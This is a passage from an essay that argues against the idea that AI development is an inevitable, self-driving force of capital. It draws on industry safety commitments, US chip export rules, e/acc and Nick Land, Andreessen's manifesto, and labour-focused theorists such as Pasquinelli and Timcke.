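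So some of the pressure that seems to come from capital actually comes from a law that legislators wrote and that regulators and courts interpret. Any of them could make a joint slowdown easier. Schneier and Sanders meant this kind of change when they recommended altering companies' incentives.

There is also reason to be suspicious when powerful people say they have no choice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed giving governments the power to block risky training and having developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. One way to judge such suspicions is to look at what companies do when they can act alone.

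In November 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, and Google and Meta did not, although all five compete for much the same customers. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They accepted no deadlines or common limits on risk, so signing required little of them. The difference shows that companies can choose whether to make modest commitments, but it doesn't show whether any of them could make a demanding one.

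Governments have more freedom to act. France and Canada signed the Paris Call, while the United States and China did not. The same month, an American rule took effect that requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, including data centres abroad. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost access to that computing power entirely. Chip makers and data-centre owners would gladly have kept selling. If the sources are right, a few officials can slow a leading AI company more than any of its competitors could, although these officials adopted the rule to win a race with China rather than to end it.

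### The techno-capital machine

Some of the most enthusiastic users of the idea that capital acts by itself are investors and engineers with considerable power over AI. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on social media in 2022 as a reply to effective altruism, a movement that had directed money and talent towards reducing the risks of AI. Its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posted as "Beff Jezos". He and his allies argued that the laws of thermodynamics favour systems that capture and use more energy, that markets and technology are the latest such system, and that people should help it grow rather than try to restrain it.

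Even if the physics were right, the advice wouldn't follow from it. Gravity pulls everything downwards, but engineers still build bridges. Land's argument has the same problem, because he went from saying that the most intelligent system would win to welcoming its victory.

The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm a16z backs many AI companies, gave these ideas a much larger audience in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). Kritik Bakış reports that he has called Land his "favorite philosopher". Andreessen credits Land with the phrase "techno-capital machine", which he uses for how markets and inventions stimulate each other. This is the same feedback loop Land describes, but Land thinks of mankind as capital's temporary host, while Andreessen writes that the machine "works for us" and produces ever more material abundance.

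Andreessen also dropped the claim that nobody can affect the process. He calls for the "conscious and deliberate propulsion" of technology to ensure that the upward spiral continues. If technology depends on people propelling it, they could also stop or change its direction. The manifesto therefore contradicts itself when it treats markets and technology as so powerful that critics are foolish to resist them, but also as fragile enough that critics might do terrible harm by slowing them down.

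Land still holds his original view. At a party in San Francisco in early 2026, where many of the guests worked for AI companies, the musician Grimes told him that she felt an urge to stop it. He predicted that AI would persuade her that "technology eating the universe is more beautiful". Kritik Bakış describes guests who seemed unsure about the world they were building and wanted Land to tell them what came next. Land thinks nobody controls where AI is going, but these guests were among the few people with some control over it.

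Belief in inevitability benefits several groups. Investors in AI gain if legislators think regulation is futile, and companies that sell AI gain if customers feel they must buy it before they know whether it helps. The belief can also comfort employees who have doubts about their work. *Extinction-level capitalism* quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who called the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience". People can profit from a correct forecast, so these benefits don't show that the belief is false.

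Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, examine where technology leaders get their picture of the future. Musk, Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos have all praised the Culture novels of Iain M. Banks, a socialist who imagined a society without money in which benevolent superintelligent machines run nearly everything. Boucher and McAvan argue that the novels help rich men present a world without politics as a happy ending that justifies the disruption on the way there. Favourite books are weak evidence of how anyone runs a company. But Boucher and McAvan also argue that the billionaires express their industry's ideology and did not create it. If so, other executives from the industry would probably hold much the same beliefs, which is relevant to the replacement test.

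*Extinction-level capitalism* retells an example from the political theorist Langdon Winner that shows how a decision can come to look inevitable. In the 1950s the University of California at Davis developed a mechanical tomato harvester, which was very productive but too expensive for small growers. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and about 32,000 jobs disappeared. A small grower in 1970 could neither afford the machine nor compete without it, so the change must have seemed inevitable to him. Yet a public university had chosen to develop the harvester, and a cheaper design might have kept more growers in business.

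Winner observes that such choices are easiest to make before people have spent money on equipment and formed habits around it. This gives Land's fatalism a little support, because changing course does become harder with time. That difficulty is also a reason to ask who is making the early choices about AI, such as where to build data centres that will operate for decades.

### Putting people back into the account

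McKenzie Wark thinks that theories of an all-powerful capital become popular when workers are losing. Wark's *Lifted AF* (2026) reviews *Exocapitalism* (2025), in which Marek Poliks and Roberto Alonso Trillo develop Land's idea. In their account, capital has moved from its human hosts into computers and now tries to rid itself of factories, staff and everything else that ties it to the ground, a process they call "lift". For example, a company that once ran hotels may prefer to own only the brand, the finance and the data, and let someone else employ the housekeepers.

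Wark notes that Deleuze and Guattari wrote after the defeat of the 1968 revolts, Land during the triumph of free-market politics, and Poliks and Trillo during the rise of what Wark calls neofascism. When popular movements are weak, capital looks like the only actor. The pattern is suggestive, but Marx doesn't fit it. He called value an automatic subject in 1867, when British trade unions were growing and the first international workers' organisation was three years old. Wark's stronger objection is that programmers spent enormous numbers of hours writing the software that allows companies to lift themselves off the ground, and a particular class of owners collects the profits.

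The Italian philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli gives workers an even larger role. In *Vectors for Workers* (2025), he argues that a theory of automation should explain why machines take one form rather than another. He sorts existing theories by whether they stress social conflict, the division of labour, the measurement of work or the pursuit of profit, and wants to combine them. His own account starts in the workshop, where managers divide a craft into simple tasks. Once a task is simple enough, a machine can take it over.

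The mathematician Charles Babbage explained in 1832 why managers do this. Suppose a skilled worker costs £6 a day and an unskilled one £2, and a job takes one day but needs skill for only a third of it. If the skilled worker does everything, the job costs £6. If the unskilled worker does the easy part, it costs £3.33. Dividing the job also lets the owner see what each part costs, and so which parts are worth mechanising. Babbage's Difference Engine, an ancestor of the computer, also grew out of the division of labour. The French mathematician Gaspard de Prony had divided the calculation of logarithmic tables among many people, and Babbage set out to build their method into a machine. On this account, the computer's design came from the way people had already organised their work, so explaining it doesn't require an intelligence from the future.

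Pasquinelli adds that owners have introduced machines mainly where labour is expensive and workers resist. Marx thought one could write a whole history of inventions made since 1830 to give capital weapons against workers' revolts. AI fits the part about expense better than the part about resistance. Companies were quick to automate programming, which is highly paid, but programmers had rarely gone on strike. It was also easier to train models to write code because a computer can check whether code works. Pasquinelli accepts that other factors play a role, and his account is most useful as a reminder that managers choose what to automate partly based on how people are paid and what they will put up with.

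Timcke, a researcher at the University of Johannesburg, also draws attention to investors. He explains the AI boom as a response to crisis, and denies that AI is an autonomous force that will renew capitalism. In his account, established industries no longer offer good enough profits, so investors put their money into AI, where developers spend more than they earn and depend on new funding to survive. He draws on the economist Giovanni Arrighi, who argued that investors in a leading economic power turn from production and trade to finance as its dominance ends. Arrighi saw this pattern in the Dutch and then the British, and Timcke suspects that the United States is now repeating it.

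If he is right, the techno-capital machine depends on people who could stop paying for it. But some of his own figures weaken his case. He puts Anthropic's annual revenue at $5 billion in 2025, when investors valued the company at about $61 billion, and at $47 billion by mid-2026. Customers who spend that much are buying something they use, whatever investors hope for. He also treats the disappointing reception of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 as a sign that progress might be nearing a ceiling, but scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen steeply since then, which suggests otherwise.

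Timcke includes poorly paid workers in his account, such as the Kenyans who label training data for one or two dollars an hour. Yet even he writes that "capital is responding by seeking new accumulation frontiers". His argument doesn't need that sentence. He could instead describe a pension fund manager who, disappointed with the returns on her other investments, buys shares in a company that builds data centres. A reader could then ask who told her to take the risk, whose savings she is using, and who will bear the loss if the data centres stand empty.
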